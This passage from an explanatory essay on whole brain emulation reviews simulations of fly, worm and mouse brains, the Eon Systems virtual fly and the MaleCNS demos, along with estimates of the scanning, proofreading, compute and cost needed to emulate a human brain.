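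A successful neuron-level simulation would show that its equations capture whatever matters for the behaviour that researchers tested. It would provide little evidence about whether the brain is a deep learning system, because success is about equally likely either way. Failure would be just as uninformative about the learning rule, because a missing receptor could ruin the simulation in either case.

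A simulation could still make it easier to determine whether the brain is a deep learning system. If the simulation included realistic plasticity, researchers could give it a task, compute the gradient for that task, and measure how closely the changes in its synapses followed the direction of steepest descent. This is much harder in an animal, where nobody can observe every synapse. The evidence would come from this comparison, because a program can reproduce synaptic changes without anyone knowing what they accomplish.

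### Copying a chip without understanding it

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied a real system that people had copied in this way, the MOS 6502, a simple processor that ran early computers such as the Apple I. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. They used this wiring diagram to build a simulation that could run classic video games.

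Jonas and Kording then treated the simulated chip like a brain and applied standard methods from neuroscience. They disabled transistors one at a time to see whether *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that the games happen to use differently, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

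Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five examined was directly related to brightness. A search for patterns across all the transistors did find the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed that the processor works by repeatedly fetching an instruction, decoding it and carrying it out.

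The simulation worked without that knowledge. It would also work if the chip were running a small gradient descent program, and the wiring diagram wouldn't show that it was.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison has limits. They simulated only the games starting up, and experiments that isolated a single operation might have revealed more. They also warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, which evolved and do far more in parallel, but they see little reason to think the same methods would give more meaningful results on brains. One important reason the chip was easier to copy than a brain is that engineers already knew exactly what a transistor does, whereas a neuron is far more complex and partly random.

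### The case for reverse-engineering

Steve Byrnes thinks this difference makes it unrealistic to copy a brain without understanding it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he contrasts two kinds of program. One is an enormous list of neurons, with each one's properties and connections. The other resembles a complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and variables with names like "value function". A scan of a particular person would supply its learned parameters, which could remain an unreadable mass of numbers.

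Byrnes's best example is the group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin during breastfeeding. They fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases milk. This behaviour is easy to describe in a sentence, but researchers needed decades to reproduce it from the properties of the neurons. A successful model, published in 2008, included chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue after dendrites release them. A simulation limited to ordinary synapses would have left out these chemicals.

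Other mechanisms act too slowly for a short experiment to reveal. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid that food, but it doesn't if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes cites a study that traced this to two chemical processes in the cortex. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste, and one lasts until about three hours after it and the other until about eight. Someone who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the previous few seconds would find it baffling. Some receptors can also set off chains of reactions that change how active a neuron's genes are or alter its learning rule.

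Byrnes doubts one possible argument for copying, that the brain's parts are easier to catalogue because it builds its many circuits from only a few kinds of them. He points to a junction in the thalamus that joins three neurons instead of two, with a dendrite that sends signals rather than receiving them, and he suspects there are many more such oddities. But he also thinks the brain can't have more than a few thousand functional components, because only about 20,000 genes code for proteins and they have to build the rest of the body too.

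As with a calculator's circuits, researchers need to know what a component of the brain is for before they can tell whether a simulation can safely leave it out. They also need this knowledge to judge how much a mismatch between the simulation and the brain matters.

Byrnes would prefer to be wrong, because people could run an unreadable copy of a kind and intelligent person but couldn't easily modify it. With a readable copy, they could enlarge its cortex or replace its human drives with a desire to raise a company's share price.

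### Arguments for copying neurons

Byrnes quotes the opposing argument from Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*. Hanson argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly isolated from the cell's other processes. Artificial ears and eyes already work because engineers could identify the relevant signals. Since the brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, understanding the cells should be enough to emulate the whole brain. Hanson argues only that this is possible eventually, and expects the necessary understanding within a millennium at most.

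The oxytocin neurons are a problem for Hanson's argument because their signals didn't stay within the usual channels. But researchers eventually reproduced the bursts from the properties of the neurons, so the example shows that copying is possible but slow. How hard it would be to copy a whole brain depends heavily on how many such exceptions there are, and nobody has counted them.

Davidad gives a more specific argument in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. Chemicals can't diffuse much further than across a synapse in that time, so any other fast signals must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. A scan of the membranes and synapses should therefore capture everything needed for thought, as long as it records their proteins as well as their shapes. Davidad thinks there is about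 a 70% chance that measuring these proteins will be an obstacle, and about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, will be one.

Davidad's argument works better for a snapshot of a brain than for a brain that learns. As one commenter on the discussion points out, most of the thinking people care about takes longer than a few seconds and may depend on changes in the synapses. In the taste-aversion example, the chemical processes last for hours, and the argument gives no reason to ignore them in a simulation with plasticity.

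Advocates also propose using organoids, which are small clumps of human neurons, to look for mechanisms they have missed. They would grow an organoid, record its activity, scan it, and check whether a simulation built from the scan produces the same activity. This would catch some missing mechanisms even if nobody knew what the neurons were for. However, an organoid performs no real function, so researchers could compare its activity but not its behaviour.

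Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 plan for whole brain emulation, suggested another test. Researchers would take an artificial network that performs a known computation, convert it into realistic model neurons, create a fake brain scan of them, and try to recover the original computation. Like the microprocessor test, this would check their methods against a known answer. The test could only cover biological details the researchers had thought to include.

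Another commenter on Byrnes's post argues that a simplified algorithm, produced by reverse-engineering the brain, could leave out some subtle behaviour, and asks how anyone could be sure that it hadn't. A copy that included every neuron would depend less on judgement about what matters, though researchers would still have to choose which properties of each neuron to measure.

Both sides want to begin by mapping a human connectome, which Byrnes expects to be the slow and expensive part. After that, only his approach would require researchers to work out the brain's learning algorithm and write it into the program. Anyone could then check whether the algorithm follows a gradient.

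## What simulations of animal brains have achieved

Every simulation of an animal's brain combines measurements with properties that researchers assume or train, in very different proportions. At one extreme, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated a fruit fly's brain from its connectome without any training. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) kept the fly's wiring fixed but trained the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses. At the other extreme, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used no connectome and trained a deep network to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to videos.

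| | Shiu and colleagues | Lappalainen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain region | Fly, whole brain | Fly, motion pathways of one eye | Mouse, visual cortex |
| Neurons | 127,400 simulated | 45,669 simulated | Tens of thousands predicted, none simulated |
| Wiring | Connectome | Connectome | None |
| Fitted values | One, by trial and error | 734, by gradient descent on a motion task | The whole network, by gradient descent on recordings |

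### A fly brain run from its wiring

Shiu and colleagues took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the connectome. A machine-learning program had already predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits others. Every neuron in the model follows the same integrate-and-fire equation, with the same threshold and time constants, which the team took from earlier fly studies. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a constant, the only value the team had to fit. With the value they chose, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

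The simulated brain is inactive until researchers stimulate some of its neurons. In the main test, they made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at 10 to 200 spikes per second and tracked the resulting activity to MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. At the lowest rate, 45 neurons responded, and at the highest, 455 did. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 became active in every run, but after the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it became active in only one run out of 100. The response therefore depends on the specific wiring, not just the network's size.

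The team then compared the model with living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron from the feeding region, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. So 101 of the 106 predictions (95%) were correct. However, only 14 types caused extension, so predicting "no" for every type would have been correct 87% of the time. Of all 164 predictions the team tested, in this experiment and others, 91% were correct. Excluding this experiment, 84% were correct.

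Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weakly salty food. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to stop the response to a strong sugar signal. In living flies, activating them made the proboscis response to a weak sugar solution less common but didn't stop the response to a solution 20 times stronger. Neurons that detect bitter tastes suppressed the response to both solutions, as the model had also predicted.

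Another prediction concerned grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated the grooming neuron, although the synapse counts suggest that both should activate it. Recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. The second group also excites three other neurons that seem to inhibit the grooming neuron in the simulation, which may explain the difference. Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* reports that a separate model identified ten types of neuron likely to coordinate grooming, and that activating one inhibitory type in real flies stopped them grooming almost immediately.

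The failures of Shiu's model help show what it is missing. A type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it does not do so in the model. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, and the simulated brain has no background activity for it to inhibit. The model was also wrong about a type called Usnea, and a genetic experiment suggested that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues expect poor results wherever a circuit depends on constant inhibition or on chemicals that act outside synapses. The model also has no hunger or other internal state, and its synapses never change.

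### The difficulty with worms

Nobody has yet reproduced the full range of behaviour of the nematode worm *C. elegans* from its wiring, though it should be much easier to simulate than animals with larger brains. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. The OpenWorm project has been working on a simulation since 2011.

Part of the difficulty is that signals also travel outside the mapped connections. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The anatomy predicted the spread of activity poorly, partly because neurons also influence each other through neuropeptides, without a synapse between them. Shiu and colleagues cite this result as a warning about their own method. Most of the worm's neurons also communicate without spikes, so the size of each signal matters as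 well as its timing.

The fly model passed tests of which neurons take part in a few reflexes, whereas the worm experiment measured how neurons throughout the animal's head affect each other, so the results don't show that researchers have solved the fly's brain but not the worm's. A model with no neuropeptides and no background activity would probably also do badly at predicting how neurons throughout a fly's head affect each other.

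### Fixed wiring and trained neurons

Lappalainen and colleagues asked whether knowing a circuit's function could make up for what the connectome omits, using the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They combined two partial wiring maps, covering 1,801 neurons, into a repeating pattern and copied it across 721 columns, roughly one for each facet of the eye. The resulting network has about 1.5 million connections.

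The unknown values were the time constant and resting voltage of each type of neuron, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. All neurons of a type share these values, so the team had to estimate only 734. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

To find them, the team showed the network clips from an animated film and trained it by backpropagation to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small extra network converted the neurons' activity into that estimate. It received only the activity at the current instant, so it couldn't detect motion itself and the simulated neurons had to. The training used no recordings from flies.

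The team trained 50 versions from different starting values, then compared the best ten with 26 earlier studies of real neurons. Biologists know whether 32 of the cell types respond more to increases or decreases in light. The typical response across the ten versions was right for all 32, and the single best version was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's motion detectors, are selective for direction and that the neurons feeding into them are not. They got the response of one input neuron, Tm4, wrong.

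Good predictions required both the wiring and the training. With the true wiring but random values for everything else, the network still predicted preferences for light or dark, but did badly on the direction of motion. A trained network also predicted poorly when its wiring specified only which types of cell connect, not which individual cells.

Even the full combination did not always predict a cell's response correctly. In some of the 50 versions, a cell type called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in flies, while in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the versions with the direction backwards did only 0.4% worse than the correct ones. A single recording from a real T4c cell would rule out the wrong versions. It would also correct the model's predictions for two neighbouring cell types,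 whose responses were reversed in those versions.

Lappalainen and colleagues separately tested when the method should work, using artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They built networks with known weights, gave a second network only the list of connections, and trained it on the same task. When neurons connected to 10% of their possible partners, activity in the two networks had a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38 because there were many more ways to perform the task. Even a noisy estimate of each connection's strength kept the correlation above 0.9. Brains have sparse connections, so the method may work on them, but researchers can't always name the task that a brain region performs.

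Gradient descent was again the researchers' way of finding values they couldn't measure. In the fly, evolution may have arrived at similar ones.

Recordings can substitute for part of a missing connectome. In *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors*, Liu and colleagues (2025) based a simulated zebrafish larva on circuits worked out from experiments. The simulated larva followed patterns moving beneath it, a behavior that helps real larvae hold their position in a current. Given new patterns, the simulation predicted kinds of neural response that nobody had described, and the researchers then found them in live fish.

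### Two approaches to the mouse cortex

The model by Wang and colleagues is a digital twin, a deep network that predicts the responses of particular neurons without simulating how they work. Its inputs are a video and measurements of the mouse's gaze direction, running speed and pupil width. A large shared part of the network, trained on several mice, extracts features from the video. A small final part combines these features into a prediction for each neuron. To model a new mouse, the researchers keep the shared part and fit only the rest, which takes much less data.

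A digital twin learns its features from the neural recordings themselves, whereas the encoding models described earlier usually borrow them from a network trained for another purpose, such as classifying photographs. Although the shared part of the model was trained only on natural videos, the model also predicted responses to moving dots and patterns of noise. What it had learned about each neuron even helped to predict the neuron's anatomical type and connections. This suggests that the model had captured properties of the cells beyond which videos excite them.

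A digital twin is still a model of neurons' responses, not of the circuit that produces them. In Shiu's simulation, a researcher can silence one neuron and see the effect on MN9. Nobody can do this in a digital twin, because it has no synapses between the neurons it predicts. A twin would be useful for testing thousands of images before trying the best ones on a mouse, but it isn't a step towards copying the mouse's brain unless someone adds the circuit.

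*Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation* (Kuriyama et al., 2025) describes the largest simulation of a mouse's cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each neuron had several compartments and its own ion channels, so the individual cells were much more detailed than those in Shiu's simulation.

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the team generated the wiring from data on cell types and on the pathways between regions. The result matches a mouse's cortex on average but isn't a copy of any particular mouse's. The simulation had no synaptic plasticity, neuromodulators, body or realistic sensory input. The achievement was running a model this large and detailed. The researchers didn't show that its activity across the cortex matches a living mouse's, or that it could see, remember or control anything.

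### Why fly neuron counts differ

Neuron counts in reports about simulated flies range from 125,000 to 167,000. These figures come from different maps, and sometimes from different versions of the same map.

| Map or model | Animal | Coverage | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model by Shiu and colleagues | One female | Brain, from an earlier version of the map | 127,400 |
| FlyWire, published 2024 | The same female | Brain, including the optic lobes | 139,255 |
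| MaleCNS, version 1.0 | One male | Brain and nerve cord | About 166,700 |

The first two rows differ because proofreaders kept adding neurons to the female's map. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes the third as covering every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of a single male. The nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, probably accounts for most of the extra neurons, though male and female brains also differ somewhat.

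Counts of connections are even harder to compare. MaleCNS has about 125 million synapses, but one program built on it uses about 25.6 million connections. The smaller figure is probably the number of connected pairs of neurons, regardless of how many synapses join each pair.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself, and eats. The announcement, reposted as Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, said that the brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, and Futurism repeated the figure. The figure may come from the proboscis experiment, in which 101 of 106 predictions were right. If so, it measures how often the model correctly predicted whether activating a type of neuron would extend the proboscis, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real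 one.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more careful, and explains how the parts fit together:

1. When the virtual body touches sugar or collects imaginary dust, the program activates the matching taste or touch neurons.
2. Shiu's brain model, with its wiring unchanged, runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two control turning, one controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
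4. Separate controllers turn these signals into movements of a body with 87 joints. A physics program works out the result over the next 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

Shiu and colleagues had already shown, without simulating a body, that the wiring links sugar to feeding and dust to grooming. In the simulation with a body, the simulated brain did the steering, but controllers trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The team fairly compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. They also chose by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the brain and how much each output neuron affects the body.

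The team fed the output of Lappalainen's network into the brain model, but they call these visual signals "decorative" because they don't currently have much effect on behaviour. The fly in the video finds its food by taste. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, but Eon used only a handful.

Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described the video as a copy of a biological brain making a body move, and said that it was neither an animation nor a reinforcement-learning policy imitating biology. His description leaves out the trained controllers. Nobody scripted the sequence of behaviours, but the fly's walk, which is the most lifelike part of the video, depends less on the connectome than any other part.

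The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* says that Eon hadn't released the code connecting the brain to the body, and plans to emulate a mouse's brain of 70 million neurons within two years. Wissner-Gross thinks emulating a mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". Eon's technical account gives reasons to doubt this. It says that a broad range of behaviour, even for a fly, will probably need additional learning, more detailed connections to the body and more recordings of neural activity, none of which a larger connectome would provide.

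### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A trained controller can make almost any brain model look convincing. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly. They sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They then used reinforcement learning to train a deep network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs.

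The result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs and the team never changed the worm's synapses. Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the trained controller. They don't report testing this. In its assessment, the journal asks for more extensive analyses but calls the evidence for their basic claim solid.

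Eon's fly is better grounded than this, since its sensory signals go to the appropriate fly neurons and earlier experiments had established what most of its output neurons do. But Brunton's result shows that realistic walking isn't evidence that a simulated brain is accurate. A better test is to shuffle the connections between its neurons, as Shiu and colleagues did, and see whether the behaviour changes. If the fly walks just as well, the connectome isn't responsible for the walking. Eon's account doesn't include such a test for the virtual fly.

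### The MaleCNS demonstrations

Researchers at Google and the Janelia Research Campus released the MaleCNS connectome on 3 September 2026. Within days, programmers had connected it to *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and *Minecraft*, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026). In the video of the Mario version, the character jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these projects in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and reports that most of those whose code he could find don't complete the loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a version that plays *Beat Saber*, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, said that she had overtrained it on one track and that it couldn't play others. It made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or used backpropagation to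 train through it. Mineault enjoys these projects but says the connectome is irrelevant in such cases.

These programmers also have to supply the values that connectomes leave out. If they tune those values to play a video game, the resulting simulation may reflect the game more than the fly's brain.

Some projects use no training and rely on a rule the programmer wrote. OKDIARIO's *Un ingeniero conecta un cerebro de mosca de 166.700 neuronas a Coinbase* (2026) describes one that trades bitcoin. The program shows the simulated eyes a price chart for half a second of simulated time. It proposes buying if a certain neuron on the right side fires at least two more times per second than its partner on the left and another neuron fires at least once. If the difference goes the other way, it proposes selling. The programmer, Alex Wormuth, says he designed this rule and didn't discover any "buy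 neurons". He also says nobody has shown the system learning to trade profitably.

A model that plays *Pong* had a clearer result: it didn't learn. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn* (Downes, 2026) suggests that fly brains may be incapable of learning the game. That is possible, but the experiment can't show it, because any learning in a simulation depends on the plasticity rule that the programmer writes. Learning also depends on the programmer's rule in Wormuth's version of *Doom*, which activates two dopamine neurons whenever the player takes damage. Even a good score wouldn't show that flies use the programmer's rule.

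The more useful feature of MaleCNS is the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons that move the legs. Eon had to replace this part of the fly with trained controllers. Pugliese and colleagues had already simulated fly wiring to identify a circuit that could generate a walking rhythm (*Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, 2025). If simulated nerve cords can also coordinate a realistic body, researchers could remove some of the training and find out how much of the walking comes from the wiring.

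Mineault calls a working loop through an intact connectome a research-grade problem, and flies are a favourable case. Their wiring is very similar from one animal to the next and determines much of how their brains function, whereas he says learning drives much of the function of the mammalian cortex. A map of a mouse's or a person's cortex would therefore leave out more of what determines its function, unless it also recorded how strong each synapse had become.

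## What simulating a human brain would take

A simulation of a particular person's brain would have to include what that person has learned as well as the wiring that people share. Researchers would need to scan that person's brain to find out which neurons connect and how strongly, because general rules about neurons don't specify an individual's memories. They would also need to discover the rules by which neurons compute and change before they could run the map of connections as a program.

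Sandberg and Bostrom set out a plan for simulating a human brain in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They argued that researchers would need only a database of the brain's low-level details and the local rules that change its state from moment to moment, and would not have to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is.

They didn't expect an emulation to follow the original exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences grow until two copies diverge. They suggested a looser standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy would then do something the original might have done.

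### Data as the bottleneck

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), depending on how much biological detail the program has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the necessary detail an open question, but they conclude that the largest computers could now run fairly simple models of a whole human brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of their findings, the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

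The two assessments also differ on which data researchers need. Sandberg and Bostrom treated estimating a neuron's properties as part of interpreting a scan. Zanichelli and colleagues list recordings of living brains as a separate requirement, because a scan leaves many of those properties undetermined.

### Scanning the brain

To trace the thinnest fibres, researchers typically image brain tissue as a grid of cubes about 10 nanometres across. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ such cubes. At two bytes per cube, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes.

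The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and average 100 to 200 million cubes per second, allowing for downtime. At that rate, one microscope would take 190,000 to 380,000 years to scan a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly estimate that 30,000 microscopes would need a decade. They put the price of an advanced microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million, so the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

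Someone then has to turn the images into a wiring diagram. The largest piece of human brain scanned at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the software's errors. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take about 300 billion hours, a year's work for 150 million people.

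Better software has already reduced this problem. In the 2025 report *Building Brains on a Computer*, project lead Max Schons says that Google Research's tracing program, PATHFINDER, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying another approach, in which each neuron produces its own combination of marker proteins. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is damaged.

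E11 Bio's method uses expansion microscopy instead of electron microscopy. Researchers embed brain tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue until a light microscope can show the synapses. In a 2025 demonstration, a standard microscope took 6.5 hours to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. At that rate, it would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain, but it is much cheaper than an electron microscope. Another light microscope is more than 50 times faster, but so far its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron.

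### What a connectome would cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* forecasts that the cost will fall to about $1 by 2030. The table shows how much researchers could spend on each neuron under three possible budgets.

| Connectome | Budget | Neurons | Affordable cost per neuron |
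|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | $1 billion | 70 million | $14 |
| Human | $100 billion | 86 billion | $1.16 |
| Human | $1 billion | 86 billion | $0.01 |

The projection puts a human connectome within the $100 billion budget around 2030, but it probably underestimates the cost because it is based on past costs for worms, flies and fish, whose neurons are much smaller than ours. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000.

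The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a detailed estimate for mapping a mouse brain in 2023. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. A breakdown by E11 Bio (2024), based on the same estimate, also includes $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons automatically.

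Schons now thinks a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. If automatic proofreading cut the Wellcome Trust's figure for proofreading by a factor of 80, proofreading would still cost about $90 million to $260 million, and imaging and automatic tracing would still cost about $1 billion. His figure therefore also depends on cheaper microscopy and computing.

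Schons estimates the cost of a human connectome by multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000. At current equipment prices, this gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one.

### What an electron-microscope map leaves out

Researchers can estimate a synapse's strength from its size in an electron microscope image, although the microscope doesn't measure strength directly. In 2021, Holler and colleagues recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same connections under an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. A scan could therefore capture some of what a person has learned, if the same relationship holds in other brain areas and in humans.

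Chemical signalling is harder to infer, since a scan shows little about receptors or the chemicals that act on them. Brains use hundreds of neuropeptides, which can affect neurons long after their release because nothing clears them away quickly. Gap junctions, where current passes directly between two cells, are also difficult to find in the images. Expansion microscopy could supply some of the missing information, since researchers can stain the enlarged tissue for particular proteins. They have stained about 20 proteins in the same sample, but only in small pieces of brain.

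Plasticity is even harder to capture, because a scan records a dead brain at one moment. Synapses can change within minutes, while new branches grow over days or weeks. Researchers can't scan the same brain again to see what changed, because preparing the tissue destroys it.

Recordings from living brains could fill some of these gaps, but not for a whole human brain. To sample 86 billion neurons 200 times a second, researchers would need 17.2 trillion measurements a second. Schons says the best optical methods record a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. These recordings come from mice with genetically modified neurons and an opening in the skull. In people, a single probe inserted during surgery has recorded up to about 100 neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

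One proposal is to learn how structure predicts function in small animals, then apply those predictions to human scans. Researchers have begun this with a zebrafish larva, recording about 70,000 of its neurons during behaviour and then scanning the same animal's brain. The plan seems sensible, but it assumes that what researchers learn from fish and flies also applies to people. Even mammals differ considerably, with mouse neurons receiving two to five times as many inputs as monkey neurons. The predictions will also be hard to check in humans if nobody can record a whole human brain.

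### Running the simulation

Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If a program stores the strength of each synapse as a four-byte number, the strengths alone would need:

- 100 trillion × 4 bytes = 0.4 petabytes, or the memory of 5,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each
- 1,000 trillion × 4 bytes = 4 petabytes, or the memory of 50,000 such GPUs

The program also has to store where each synapse leads. As in the genome calculation, identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits, or nearly five bytes. These addresses would raise the total to about 0.9 to 9 petabytes, which would fill the memory of about 11,000 to 110,000 GPUs.

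Schons similarly estimates that simulating a human brain with very simple neurons would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 20,000 GPUs. AI companies already have clusters of this size. In 2024, xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100 GPUs, with about 8 petabytes of memory and a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Companies have since built larger clusters.

Moving the data is harder than storing it. A standard simulation updates every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. To keep up with a real brain, a GPU holding 80 gigabytes of synapse data would have to read 800 terabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so the simulation would run more than 200 times slower.

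A program could instead update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Human neurons often fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest. At one spike per second, each synapse would need one update per second instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this approach to reduce the total computation by a few orders of magnitude, though the reduction is smaller if many neurons fire at once. Most simulation software doesn't yet support this method well.

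In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported the closest attempt so far, a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, mainly because the GPUs had to wait for messages from one another. The team estimated the wiring from brain scans that divided the tissue into blocks 3 millimetres across, and gave each neuron, on average, only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. The simulation was mostly a test of the computers, since the wiring didn't come from a connectome.

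The hardware estimates could also be far too low. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia. Their more detailed version gives each neuron only five compartments, while a highly detailed model might need hundreds. Even for simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons, their report gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while Schons gives 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶.

### When a human emulation could exist

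Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He bases these optimistic estimates on conversations with experts and trends in technology. They assume that researchers first successfully emulate a brain of fewer than a million neurons, which he thinks could take three to eight years and about $100 million.

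He is very uncertain. He says the costs could be ten times higher and a human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. That would push it back to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in a May 2026 article that emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away. This is weak confirmation because the article is about the same report, which the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote.

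Schons's dates are for emulating a generic human brain. He expects researchers to combine data from many individuals because they won't have enough from any one person. The first emulation would therefore not be a copy of a particular person and their memories, a goal he considers more speculative.

The dates also depend on a large increase in funding. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. At that rate, a $100 billion connectome would take 200 years of funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

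### Whether AI would speed up the work or arrive first

AI has already made some of the work faster. Besides tracing neurons, it can compress the images by up to 128 times, and researchers have trained networks to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from tissue structure alone. If AI systems learn to do most scientific work, they could also design experiments, write better simulation software and search for the missing learning rules. Forecast dates based on past trends could then be much too late.

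Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole project this much, because many steps depend on one another and most of the bottlenecks are physical. Chemicals take time to soak into tissue, and someone has to build and run the microscopes. If AI made everything except the imaging instantaneous in the Wellcome Trust's 17-year mouse project, the project would still take about five years, which is 3.4 times faster. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but they cost money and take time to build. Experiments on learning also take as long as the learning itself.

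The argument that human-level AI would arrive before brain emulation is stronger. An AI able to take over most of the emulation research would already be close to human level or past it, so even if it sped up that research, human-level AI would probably still arrive first. Schons began studying emulation partly because he hoped it could help make AI share human values, but he is now less sure because AI is developing so fast.

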